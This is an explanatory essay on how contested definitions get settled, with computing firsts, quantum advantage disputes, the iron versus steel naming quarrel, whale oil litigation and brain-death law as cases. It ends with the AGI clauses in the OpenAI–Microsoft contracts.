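The first programmable digital machine was Konrad Zuse's Z3. It had no instruction for choosing between two steps, though Raúl Rojas showed in 1998 that a very slow program could get around this. The first electronic digital machine was the ABC, which John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry designed to solve up to 29 simultaneous equations. Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, was the first electronic machine that was at least partly programmable, and ENIAC was the first that was also general-purpose. If a computer must keep its program in the same rewritable memory as its data, the first was the Manchester Baby.

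The historian Michael Williams remarked that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun (Shustek, *Programming the ENIAC*, 2016). Ensmenger's *Priority controversies in computer science* traces the remark to Williams's essay in the book *The First Computers*.

The adjectives need interpreting too. Many textbooks date the birth of the stored-program computer to 21 June 1948, when the Baby ran a 17-line program that found the highest factor of 2¹⁸. The program took 52 minutes to reach an answer that was already known. The historians Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope found logs and handwritten notes showing that ENIAC had begun a far more complex program on 12 April that year. By then its operators entered coded instructions on banks of switches instead of rewiring it for each problem. This program had 840 instructions, simulated neutrons during nuclear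 fission and produced useful new results.

ENIAC could read the switches but not change them, so its program was in what we now call read-only memory. Shustek, the founding chairman of the Computer History Museum, doesn't think this should disqualify it, because many modern microprocessors also keep their programs in read-only memory. He adds that readers can disagree and choose their own adjectives.

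Experts do not agree on why the stored program matters. The historian Doron Swade asked many of them, and nobody challenged its status as the defining feature of a modern computer. Yet he found that "we struggle when required to articulate its significance in simple terms". The phrase "stored program" is also newer than the machines people judge by it. Hsu reports that it emerged at IBM in 1949 and that historians took it up in the 1970s. Similarly, people may one day identify the first AGI by a feature that today's definitions do not mention.

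Haigh and his co-authors split the vague term "stored program" into three narrower ideas. One covers hardware, another the way a machine's parts are organised, and the third, which they call the "modern code paradigm", what the code can do. They claim a first for ENIAC only under the third. Haigh told Hsu that he also asks whether he would care about an event if it had come second. He would still care about the fission simulation, but not about a test program with a known answer.

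The argument over which computer was first caused little trouble for people who used computers, because borderline cases soon stopped appearing. By the end of the 1950s, nearly every new machine sold simply as a "computer" was electronic, digital and general-purpose and kept its program in memory. Manufacturers of analog machines called them "analog computers". People who would have disagreed about whether the ABC or Colossus was a computer could therefore agree about the new machines. Disputes over whether a system is AGI could end the same way if later systems satisfy every serious definition, leaving only an argument about which system was first.

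### The patent trial

ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, applied to patent it on 26 June 1947 and received the patent in 1964. By then Sperry Rand owned the rights, and it demanded royalties from other computer makers. It first asked Honeywell for $250 million and later for $20 million. The two companies sued each other on 26 May 1967.

The judge, Earl Larson, had to decide whether the patent was valid and whether Sperry Rand had broken competition law. Neither question required him to say what a computer is. The trial took more than 135 days, and the lawyers marked over 32,000 exhibits, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp. and Illinois Scientific Developments, Inc.* (1973).

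To collect royalties on all kinds of machines, Sperry Rand had described the patent as covering "the invention of the Automatic Electronic Digital Computer". Larson held the company to that description, so any earlier machine that fitted it counted against the patent. According to Iowa State University's *Patent/Court Case*, Mauchly testified that the ABC could solve only a special class of problems, while he had wanted a versatile machine. This was true, but the ABC still fitted Sperry Rand's description, which did not include "general-purpose" or "programmable".

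Larson found the patent invalid for several reasons, including these:

- **Public use.** American law barred a patent if the invention had been in public use in the country for more than a year before the application. ENIAC had been running calculations for the hydrogen bomb since December 1945, and the Army had demonstrated it to the press on 1 February 1946.
- **Sale.** Two of ENIAC's arithmetic units had worked together as a "small ENIAC" by July 1944. Larson held that this, too, was an automatic electronic digital computer, and that the Army had bought it too long before the application.
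- **Derivation.** Larson found that "Eckert and Mauchly did not themselves first invent the automatic electronic digital computer" and had derived it from Atanasoff.

The finding on derivation rested largely on Mauchly's visit to Atanasoff in Iowa in June 1941. He stayed about five days, saw demonstrations of the unfinished ABC and had the chance to read a 35-page description of it. That September he wrote to ask Atanasoff whether he might build a machine using some of its features, possibly even an "Atanasoff Calculator". The name "Atanasoff–Berry computer" came out of the lawsuit. The Independent reports that Eckert and Mauchly maintained until they died that they had learned nothing important from the ABC. In their favour, the two machines worked quite differently. The ABC added binary numbers with logic circuits, while ENIAC counted pulses in decimal.

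The ruling ended the dispute over money. Sperry Rand did not appeal, and under a 1971 Supreme Court decision, a patent owner who had lost a fair trial on validity could not normally enforce the patent against anyone else. The ruling therefore protected other manufacturers as well as Honeywell. According to the University of Pennsylvania Archives, historians generally regard the case as the definitive forum for patent claims to the computer.

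A different court had ruled for Sperry Rand in 1962 because Bell Telephone Laboratories had not produced enough evidence that ENIAC was in public use. Honeywell's lawyers had almost unlimited money to search for more evidence and found letters the earlier judge had not seen. So even a court's answer to a factual question depended on who had reason to pay for the research.

Historians could keep arguing because they were asking different questions. The court had to decide whether ENIAC was in public use by June 1946, and Larson found it had been in "constant practical use" since the previous December. According to Hsu, Haigh and his co-authors describe its first six months as a limbo between experiment and real work. Even later, it was so unreliable that only 5% of its working week went to production, according to one newspaper report. The ABC never did the job Atanasoff built it for, and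 it influenced later machines only through Mauchly, if at all. Someone who cares about influence may reasonably give ENIAC more credit than the court did. An article in Invention & Technology argues that little in ENIAC supported a significant patent, but its reason is that Harvard's electromechanical Mark I had already shown that a digital computer could be general-purpose.

In the same decision, Larson also named Eckert and Mauchly as the inventors of ENIAC. He said that other engineers on the team had probably made inventive contributions, although Honeywell had not proved which.

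### The machine that was missing from the record

Neither side at the trial could properly use Colossus as evidence, because the British government was still keeping it secret. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, had built it to help break the cipher that protected the German high command's messages. It used about 2,400 tubes, compared with almost 18,000 in ENIAC. Ten Colossus machines were running by the end of the war, and the British then dismantled most of them. Flowers later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank refused because it did not believe the machine would work, and he was not allowed to say that he had already built several.

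The British government released the first photographs of Colossus in 1975, two years after Larson's ruling. Until then, the standard histories named ENIAC as the first electronic computer because Colossus was secret. Earlier disclosure would have made little difference to the patent case, since American law disregarded machines used only abroad. But once Colossus was public, people had to add "general-purpose" to ENIAC's title to keep it accurate. If an AI company built AGI and used it only internally, historians could make a similar mistake about which system came first.

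### Whether a rock computes

Philosophers ask the more basic question of what makes any physical object a computer. Their answers matter most to people who think the brain is one.

A simple definition is that an object computes if its physical states correspond to the steps of a computation. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost everything would then count as a computer. Suppose a program makes a device pass through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock lying in the sun warms up slightly, so it is in a different physical state in each of those seconds. We can call these states 1 to 4. If "A" means "state 1 or state 3" and "B" means "state 2 or state 4", the rock has passed through A, B, A, B, and by this definition it has run the program. Putnam generalised the argument to every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between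 them.

John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer interprets an object, so scientists could not discover it as a physical property of the object.

The usual reply is that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock has already done, whereas a computer would have done something different if its user had typed something else. Whoever writes the labels must also know the right sequence in advance, so the rock can't be used to work it out. Chalmers argued in the 1990s that to count as a computer, an object must have separate parts that would respond correctly to every possible input. This requirement excludes rocks and walls, so Putnam's argument defeats only a very loose definition.

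Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A pocket calculator qualifies, and it could do the same job with relays, tubes or transistors. A rock does not qualify, because nothing about it has the function of following a rule. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because the rules of digestion depend on the chemistry of the food.

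Critics reply that this account still depends on observers, who decide what the voltages stand for. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if low means 1. Piccinini can answer that the circuit responds to voltages in the same way whatever we call them. Another difficulty for the account is that it is not always clear what gives a mechanism its function, especially when nobody designed it.

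In his 2008 paper *Computers*, Piccinini also classified the machines themselves, with explicit criteria for terms such as "programmable", "special-purpose" and "digital". He kept the adjectives that historians argue about, without favoring any of them.

Engineers did not need an exact definition of "computer". A company buying one in 1955 wanted to know how many numbers it could store and how long the payroll would take. The field did get an exact definition of which mathematical functions a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed one in 1936. Their definitions looked very different, but Turing soon proved that they picked out the same functions. Most mathematicians took this as good evidence that both definitions were right. The main definitions of AGI have not converged in this way.

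A field can therefore classify its central object without a general definition, as long as people can check whether the object does the work they want. AGI is harder to classify because many people want more from it than work. The question of whether a machine really understands is much closer to Searle's question than to the payroll manager's.

### Claims about quantum machines

Companies still make disputed claims about what their computers can do. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't fully describe the group. A full description of 300 qubits can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. "Quantum advantage", or "quantum supremacy" in older usage, means that a quantum computer has done something no ordinary (classical)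 computer can do in practice.

In 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had done in 200 seconds a calculation that would take the best supercomputer about 10,000 years, according to FirstPrinciples. IBM replied that a supercomputer with enough disk space could do it in two and a half days. Its researchers praised the experiment but wrote that it "should not be viewed as proof" of quantum supremacy (Fortune, 2019). Other groups then improved the classical methods until ordinary machines could run the calculation. In 2023 IBM made its own claim, for a more useful problem. Miles Stoudenmire of the Flatiron Institute in New York and his collaborators matched that result with classical methods too, according to Scientific American's *Controversial 'Quantum Advantage' Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave*.

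D-Wave, a Canadian company, has faced doubts about the speed of its machines. It sold the first in 2011, and for years critics also questioned whether it was a quantum computer at all. D-Wave's machines specialise in annealing, in which the qubits start in a simple state and settle towards a low-energy arrangement, and they cannot run arbitrary quantum programs. Similarly, people who require a computer to be general-purpose don't count the ABC as one.

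In March 2025 D-Wave reported in *Science* that it had simulated magnetic materials beyond the reach of classical machines. Quantum Computing Report gives its estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match the largest simulations. Rivals answered within days:

- Dries Sels of New York University said that his group had done similar calculations on a laptop in two hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Quantum computing firm D-Wave claims it has demonstrated quantum supremacy*.
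- Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, at the Swiss university EPFL, said they had tackled the same problem in three days with four graphics processors, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. D-Wave replied that their work did not challenge its claims.

Stoudenmire's group published a fuller answer in *Science* in 2026. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* (2026) explains that the group combined an algorithm from the 1980s with tensor networks, which are linked tables of numbers. Joseph Tindall, the lead author, compares a tensor network to a zip file for the full quantum description. He did many of the first calculations on a laptop, according to SciTechDaily's *Physicists Solve a "Quantum-Only" Problem Using an Ordinary Laptop*.

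D-Wave answered that this was an isolated advance and did not replicate its whole result. It listed four gaps, one of them about which measured quantities the classical method could produce. The Flatiron simulations covered qubits in square, cubic and diamond lattices, while D-Wave had also used a fourth arrangement, in which each qubit in one group connects to every qubit in another. The million-year estimate assumed one particular classical method, so a better method could refute it even if D-Wave is right that its whole result was not replicated. Daniel Lidar of the University of Southern California, who has worked with D-Wave, told Physics World that he expected the contest to continue and the quantum lead to become harder to dispute.

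The same argument over what counts as the task came up in May 2026. Q-CTRL, a quantum software company, reported that an IBM processor had simulated interacting electrons in under three minutes, compared with 160 hours for a standard classical method on a laptop. A rival company, Algorithmiq, then calculated one of the quantities from the simulation classically in two and a half minutes. PostQuantum (2026) first concluded that this greatly weakened the claim, but dropped that conclusion after Q-CTRL pointed out that the rival method has to calculate each quantity separately, and that calculating even one large group of them would take longer than 160 hours.

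If only a quantum computer can do a calculation, no classical computer can check the answer by repeating it (Starr 2026, *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*). In July 2026 IBM and its partners presented three experiments designed to get round this problem. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* counts a result as quantum advantage only if researchers can also rigorously validate it.

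One of the experiments, with the University of Chicago, starts by measuring how well the quantum machine runs a circuit that classical computers can simulate easily. The researchers then add operations that make the circuit hard to simulate but leave its built-in error checks intact, and discard every run that fails a check. From the easy circuit's results and the error checks, they calculate the hard computation's fidelity, or how close it came to the intended computation. In the version they revised in September, the machine collected 1,389 accepted samples in 14.5 minutes, and the fidelity was at least 0.349 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) notes that the fidelity figure depends on assumptions about the machine's noise.

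Algorithmiq ran another of the experiments and invited likely critics, including researchers from the Flatiron Institute and EPFL, to try the problem with their best classical methods. According to Algorithmiq, those methods gave conflicting results, while the quantum results stayed stable across several processors with different noise. Stability is weaker evidence than agreement with a known correct answer, because several machines could share an error, but it gives critics something definite to investigate.

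These disputes are easier to settle than the one about AGI because the parties broadly agree on what would refute a claim. Anyone who doubts a claim can try to do the same task on an ordinary computer. Since 2025 a public Quantum Advantage Tracker has listed the claims alongside the best classical attempts, and companies on both sides submit their data to it. But the parties still argue about what counts as the same task and how accurate a classical answer must be, and nobody can show that a better classical method won't be found later.

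No claim had settled the argument by late 2026. BlueQubit, an American company, reported that a commercially available IBM processor had produced a million samples in 19 seconds, a job it estimated would take a leading supercomputer 110 years. HuffPost's Greek edition added that better classical algorithms might shorten that time. Exame reported on 30 November that later studies had already enabled classical computers to simulate and verify more of IBM's July tests.

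## When markets, courts and hospitals could not wait for the experts

The judge in Honeywell v. Sperry Rand could rule on a patent without saying what a computer is. In other cases, people have had to classify the disputed thing itself. American customs officers had to charge duty on a new metal as either iron or steel. A New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. Doctors have to decide whether a patient on a ventilator is dead before a surgeon may remove the heart. Expert definitions do not always prevail when they conflict with practical needs or everyday meanings.

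### A metal that would not harden

Before the 1850s, people in the iron trade distinguished steel from iron by how much carbon it contained. Wrought iron contained almost none, steel between 0.2% and 1%, and brittle cast iron 2% or more. A smith could harden steel by heating it red-hot and plunging it into water, but wrought iron stayed soft. The American metallurgist Henry Howe wrote in *The Nomenclature of Iron* (1877) that until a few years earlier every authority had treated this ability to harden as the essential quality of steel.

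In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a process in England for blowing air through molten crude iron. The oxygen burned away carbon and other impurities while keeping the metal hot without fuel. In older methods the iron stiffened into a pasty ball as it grew purer, trapping bits of slag. Bessemer's metal stayed liquid, so it came out uniform and free of slag, and railways found that rails made from it were less likely to crack open. But some of it contained too little carbon to harden, which made it wrought iron by the old test, although nobody had worked it with a hammer.

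The makers of Bessemer metal sold it as steel. Alexander Holley, who designed all but one of the first generation of American Bessemer plants, defined steel as an alloy of iron "cast while in a fluid state into a malleable ingot", whatever its carbon content. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the historian Thomas Misa describes the resulting quarrel with those who defined steel by its carbon content. Two groups of metals counted as steel under one definition but not the other.

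| Metal | Fully melted? | Hardens? | By carbon | By melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Bessemer metal | Yes | No | Wrought iron | Steel |
| Hard Bessemer metal | Yes | Yes | Steel | Steel |
| Blister, shear and puddled steel | No | Yes | Steel | Wrought iron |
| Puddled iron | No | No | Wrought iron | Wrought iron |

A lot of money depended on the name. In 1875 steel rails sold for $69 a ton and iron rails for $48, and a slump had left rail mills running at less than a third of capacity. Howe suggested that some makers called their product steel because the public associated the word with quality. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a jeweller could sell brass as gold. Holley answered in *What is Steel?* that the trade had more or less settled the matter and that a few "high metallurgical authorities" were trying to disturb it.

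Misa found that people's positions closely matched their employers' interests. No maker of fully melted steel supported the carbon definition, whose defenders included professors at Columbia, Lafayette and Lehigh. John Pearse, a former manager of Pennsylvania Steel, attacked Holley's definition 16 months after resigning from the company. These interests explain who took which side, but they don't show that either definition was bad, since the ability to harden and freedom from slag are both real and useful properties.

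### Four names for four metals

In 1876 an international committee tried to give each property its own word. The American Institute of Mining Engineers' *Philadelphia Meeting* reproduces its report, in which the committee cited lawsuits over the meaning of "steel" as one reason for acting. The committee proposed to call metal "steel" if it hardens and "iron" if it does not, preceded by "ingot" if the metal had been liquid or "weld" if it had not. The four names were weld iron, weld steel, ingot iron and ingot steel, with German and French equivalents. Holley chaired the committee and signed the report, although it reserved "steel" for the metals his opponents meant by the word.

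The scheme was clear and left no room for argument, but it would have renamed soft Bessemer steel "ingot iron". The steelmaker William Metcalf opposed it as a set of "new and confusing terms" in *Can The Commercial Nomenclature Of Iron Be Reconciled To The Scientific Definitions*. The scheme did better in Germany, where the metallurgist Hermann Wedding had proposed the word *Flusseisen*, or "ingot iron". Wedding told the Americans in *The Nomenclature of Iron* that nobody could simply change what a German word meant. According to Sauveur's *What is Iron, What is Steel?* (1925), Germans kept calling the soft metal *Flusseisen*, while the United States, England and France generally followed the definition by melting.

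The committee itself noted that merchants and professionals in Britain and America already called the soft metal steel. In America, the railways then made this usage very hard to change. By 1880 the Bessemer process produced 86% of American steel, and rail mills used 83% of that. Railway managers wanted rails without welds that might give way, and cared much less whether the metal would harden. The government also supported this usage in May 1878, when the Treasury, after 18 months of lobbying by American manufacturers, reclassified imported metal from another melting process as steel, which carried a higher duty than iron.

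Buyers who needed precision specified the metal's chemical content instead of relying on the name "steel". The Pennsylvania Railroad ordered rails with 0.35% carbon, and by 1880 such specifications were standard in America. By then iron and steel rails also sold for nearly the same price, so the name was worth less, and the public quarrel died down.

The textbooks followed slowly. In Misa's sample of 27, every book published before 1880 used the carbon definition, and books from the next two decades were evenly split. Between 1900 and 1909, 60% of the books defined steel by melting and 27% by carbon. Howe complained in 1891 that his side had silenced its opponents' arguments but could not resist "the momentum of an incipient custom".

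Experts kept trying to define steel. Howe chaired another committee, whose 1906 report appears in the International Association for Testing Materials' *The Uniform Nomenclature Of Iron And Steel* (1908). Albert Sauveur, a Harvard metallurgist who served as secretary to a committee under Howe, says he accepted "in a spirit of resignation" a definition based on whether the metal had been melted. Then a company began to make almost pure iron in a steel furnace. Because the metal had been liquid, the definition made it steel, which Sauveur thought offended common sense. In 1921 he proposed defining steel as an alloy of iron and carbon, usually with some manganese. A gap in carbon content made it easier to separate the new iron from steel, since the iron contained at most 0.03% carbon and the mildest steels seldom less than 0.05%.

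Modern definitions do go by composition, and usually put the upper limit for carbon at about 2%. But they don't require steel to harden, so the soft metal that Howe wanted to exclude still counts as steel. The trade decided which metals were called steel, and the experts later replaced the trade's reason for it. This was easier because the old unmelted steels had almost disappeared by the 1930s, and few people were left to argue for them.

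### Three barrels of whale oil

To protect buyers from contaminated oil, New York's legislature required sellers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded. Inspectors could demand $25 for every barrel that broke the rule. In 1818 Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and an inspector named James Maurice sued him for the penalty. Judd replied that whale oil is not fish oil. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* describes the trial, held on 30 and 31 December.

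Maurice's lawyers argued that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and quoted scripture in support. Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The Swedish naturalist Linnaeus had moved whales from the fishes to the mammals 60 years earlier, because they have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young. The jury took 15 minutes to find for the inspector.

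The jurors may have believed every word Mitchill said about anatomy. They had to decide what the legislature meant by "fish oil", and a legislature that wants clean oil on the market has no obvious reason to care whether the animal breathes air. A zoologist can explain how whales differ from cod but has no special knowledge of what lawmakers had in mind. (By that test, a legislature that wrote "fish" in a law about breeding seasons might have meant something else.)

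Judd asked for a new trial. The presiding judge waited because he knew that the legislature was considering a new bill. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. The judge took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, so he turned Judd down, but other whale oil dealers got the exemption Judd had wanted. Maurice resigned because the narrower job was no longer worth having. The legislators had solved the problem by naming the product they wanted inspected, without taking a position on whether whales are fish.

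The zoologists' view spread slowly despite the verdict. In *Moby-Dick* (1851), Herman Melville's narrator still defines a whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". Today children learn that whales are mammals. Metzger and colleagues count the change as a case in which the public gave up a folk classification for a scientific one.

Popular usage does not always give way like this. Cooks still count green beans as vegetables because the distinction between sweet and savoury is useful to them. Hardly anybody needed whales to be fish, especially after petroleum replaced whale oil in lamps, so speakers could follow the zoologists without losing a useful distinction. Many biologists now prefer to group animals strictly by descent. All land vertebrates descend from fish, so a group that contained every fish and all their descendants would include both whales and people. Mitchill's comparison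 of whales to people would still hold, although he made it to argue that whales are not fish.

### When a heart outlasts a brain

For most of history, doctors did not have to choose between the heart and the brain as the test of death. A patient whose brain failed stopped breathing, and the heart stopped within minutes. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep the blood oxygenated and the heart beating after the brain had been destroyed.

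Transplants made the question urgent. Organs deteriorate quickly without blood, so surgeons prefer to take them while the heart still beats, but removing a living patient's heart would kill the patient. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. In August 1968, a committee of 13 at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what it called irreversible coma, which it proposed as a new criterion of death. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. Doctors were to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. The committee considered a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity useful confirmation.

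The Harvard committee gave two practical reasons for a new criterion of death. Patients who could never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplantation. The committee gave very little argument that a warm body with a beating heart was dead.

Courts also had to decide when a person was dead. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), in *By Statute or by Common Law?*, mention two English murder cases, decided together in 1981, in which the defendants questioned whether their victims had died. Britain left the matter to doctors and judges, but American states passed laws. Lawyers' and doctors' organisations drafted three similar model laws in the 1970s before they agreed on one, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. A presidential commission published the arguments for it in 1981, and most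 states adopted it with few or no changes.

Under the act, a person is dead if they have irreversibly lost circulation and breathing, or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine this by "accepted medical standards". Lawmakers set the criterion and left the tests to the medical profession. A law on AGI might similarly define the term and let a technical body choose the benchmarks.

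This division of labour worked well in hospitals but left a mismatch between the law and medical practice. In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the neurologist James Bernat (2023) reports that up to half of the patients who meet the standard tests still have some function in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. Doctors declare these patients dead, but on a literal reading of the act the patients are alive. The American Academy of Neurology considers the remaining function inconsequential. The Hastings Center called the mismatch a serious problem because the act refers to medical standards that do not match its own wording.

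The word "irreversible" also caused trouble. Some donors die when their hearts stop after doctors withdraw treatment, and surgeons remove the organs soon afterwards. Doctors could perhaps have restarted some of those hearts, but they had agreed not to try. The loss of circulation is then permanent, because it will not come back, but it is not strictly irreversible. The director of the presidential commission's staff told Bernat that the drafters had not noticed the difference and had meant "permanent" when they wrote "irreversible".

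In 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by brain criteria after complications from throat surgery. Her mother disagreed and moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject brain death on religious grounds. Jahi was legally dead in California and legally alive in New Jersey until 2018, when New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

### The revision that stalled

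In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising its definition of death. Its committees accepted that when the law and good medical practice differ, the law should generally change. One draft replaced the requirement that all brain functions be lost with a requirement of permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. These criteria were much closer to what doctors test at the bedside.

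The draft satisfied too few people. Two Catholic bodies, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that it would replace whole brain death with partial brain death, and asked the commission to keep the old wording. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death* (2023) supported a clarification but otherwise reaffirmed the act. Some religious and patient groups opposed any brain-based criterion, according to NYU Langone Health. Of 41 organisations that sent comments in the first seven months of 2023, 34 wanted a revision, but they disagreed about what it should be.

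The commission paused the work in September 2023 without agreeing on a text. Thumma and colleagues, who led the drafting, wrote that broad agreement would take more time and that changing an existing law is difficult in different ways from writing the first one. Doctors and courts needed a rule in 1980, when many states had none, but by 2023 hospitals had a usable rule and each proposed improvement threatened some group.

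Experts were also divided by profession. When Bernat lectures on brain death, nearly all neurologists accept the concept and most philosophers criticise it. Some philosophers have argued that permanent loss of consciousness should count as death. Medical societies and lawmakers everywhere have rejected this because it would classify some patients who breathe without a machine as dead. Britain's narrower criterion, which requires only the brainstem to fail, has caused less difficulty in practice. It gives the same diagnoses as the American one except in rare cases where brainstem damage spares the rest of the brain.

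### Which settlements lasted

| | Steel | Whale oil | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Makers, railways and customs officials | A jury, then the legislature | Doctors and state legislatures |
| What depended on it | $21 a ton in 1875, and import duty | A $75 penalty and an inspector's job | Organ donation, the end of treatment, murder charges |
| How long it held | The soft metal is still steel | Until the legislature changed the law | More than 40 years |
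| Whether experts changed it | They changed the definition but not the metals it covers | Not the verdict, but the public came to follow zoologists | They tried, and paused in 2023 |

Practical people prevailed over the academic metallurgists and over Mitchill. It is harder to say who won the dispute over the definition of death, because the doctors were both the experts and the people who needed an answer. They largely got the rule they wanted, and those who still object are mainly philosophers, religious groups and families. New cases keep arising because hospitals keep using ventilators, whereas the steel dispute faded partly because the awkward cases disappeared.

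Railways buying steel could specify its carbon content, and New York's legislators could name liver oil, so neither had to settle the disputed word. A hospital could likewise write separate rules for switching off a ventilator and for removing organs. But somebody would still have to decide when a person is dead, because inheritance, life insurance, marriage and the law of murder all depend on it.

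"AGI" is closer to "steel" in this respect, because only a few contracts and laws depend on it so far, and new ones can still use narrower conditions. If hundreds of laws came to use "AGI" as a trigger, a later expert panel with a better definition would face the same resistance the commissioners faced in 2023.

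## Contracts, bets and laws that depend on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract in 2019, tried three ways of deciding when it had arrived, and took it out in 2026. Other people have bet on AGI, and lawmakers have started to write rules for systems like it. All of them had to specify in writing what would count, and most chose criteria for something other than general intelligence.

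Other industries have faced the same choice. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the OpenAI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified type of disaster strikes. Early bonds had opaque terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. Newer bonds tend to use a trigger that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given place. Companies that buy biotech firms likewise often promise an extra payment if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

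Some catastrophe bonds pay an insurer only if the wind reaches a set speed, which is easy to measure. But a slow, wet storm can ruin thousands of houses without reaching that speed, and then the insurer gets nothing from the bond. Insurers call this mismatch between the trigger and the damage "basis risk". Anyone who writes a contract about AGI can either define AGI itself, and risk a long argument about whether it has arrived, or choose a measurable stand-in and accept some basis risk.

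### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself.

| Agreement | Deciding fact | Who could trigger it | What OpenAI gained if AGI came | What Microsoft kept if it did not |
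|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Sole rights to the new technology | Its licence |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Apparently still the board | Sole rights to the new technology | Its licence |
| October 2025 | An expert panel verifies AGI | OpenAI, by declaring AGI | An end to revenue payments and to Microsoft's exclusive rights | Payments and exclusive rights |
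| April 2026 | The date | Nobody | Nothing | The same as if AGI came |

The 2019 contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in a 2026 trial. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The companies had copied the definition almost word for word from OpenAI's charter, including the vague word "most". A charter can be vague because it describes an aim, but a lawyer has to be able to tell from a licence whether it covers the next model.

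The two companies could accept the vagueness because they had agreed that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft would have no say. According to Reuters, this was probably an easy concession in 2019. Microsoft had more to lose from it as the models improved and its investment grew to $13 billion.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a further agreement in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. That is a reasonable point to end a licence, because OpenAI could then pay Microsoft and the other early investors everything it owed them, but it is an odd definition of AGI because it has nothing to do with intelligence.

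The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both. On that reading, a narrow program that earned $100 billion by trading shares would not have been AGI, and neither would a highly capable general system that nobody could make money from.

OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold looked distant. But the word "ability" weakened the test, because judging whether a new model could make $100 billion requires a forecast, while an accountant can check what a company has already made. OpenAI's board and Microsoft would have had reasons to bias that forecast in opposite directions.

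### The expert panel that never sat

In October 2025 the companies changed both the procedure and the stakes. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI. A verdict would still have decided several things:

- Microsoft's licence, and its Azure cloud service's right to be the only seller of programming access to OpenAI's models, were exclusive until AGI.
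- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts the share at about 20%.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one. The panel protected Microsoft against OpenAI declaring AGI to save money. The published terms gave Microsoft no way to start the process itself, though it had little reason to do so.

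The companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. The chemists and physicists who judged claims to new elements had published their criteria first, and the laboratories had accepted them. An AGI panel might have had to work out its criteria during a dispute, when both companies could already calculate what each interpretation would cost them.

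Under the same agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration that AGI had been achieved, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. Engineers can measure computing power without a panel, so the companies used it where they could and kept "AGI" for the provisions they could not define with a number.

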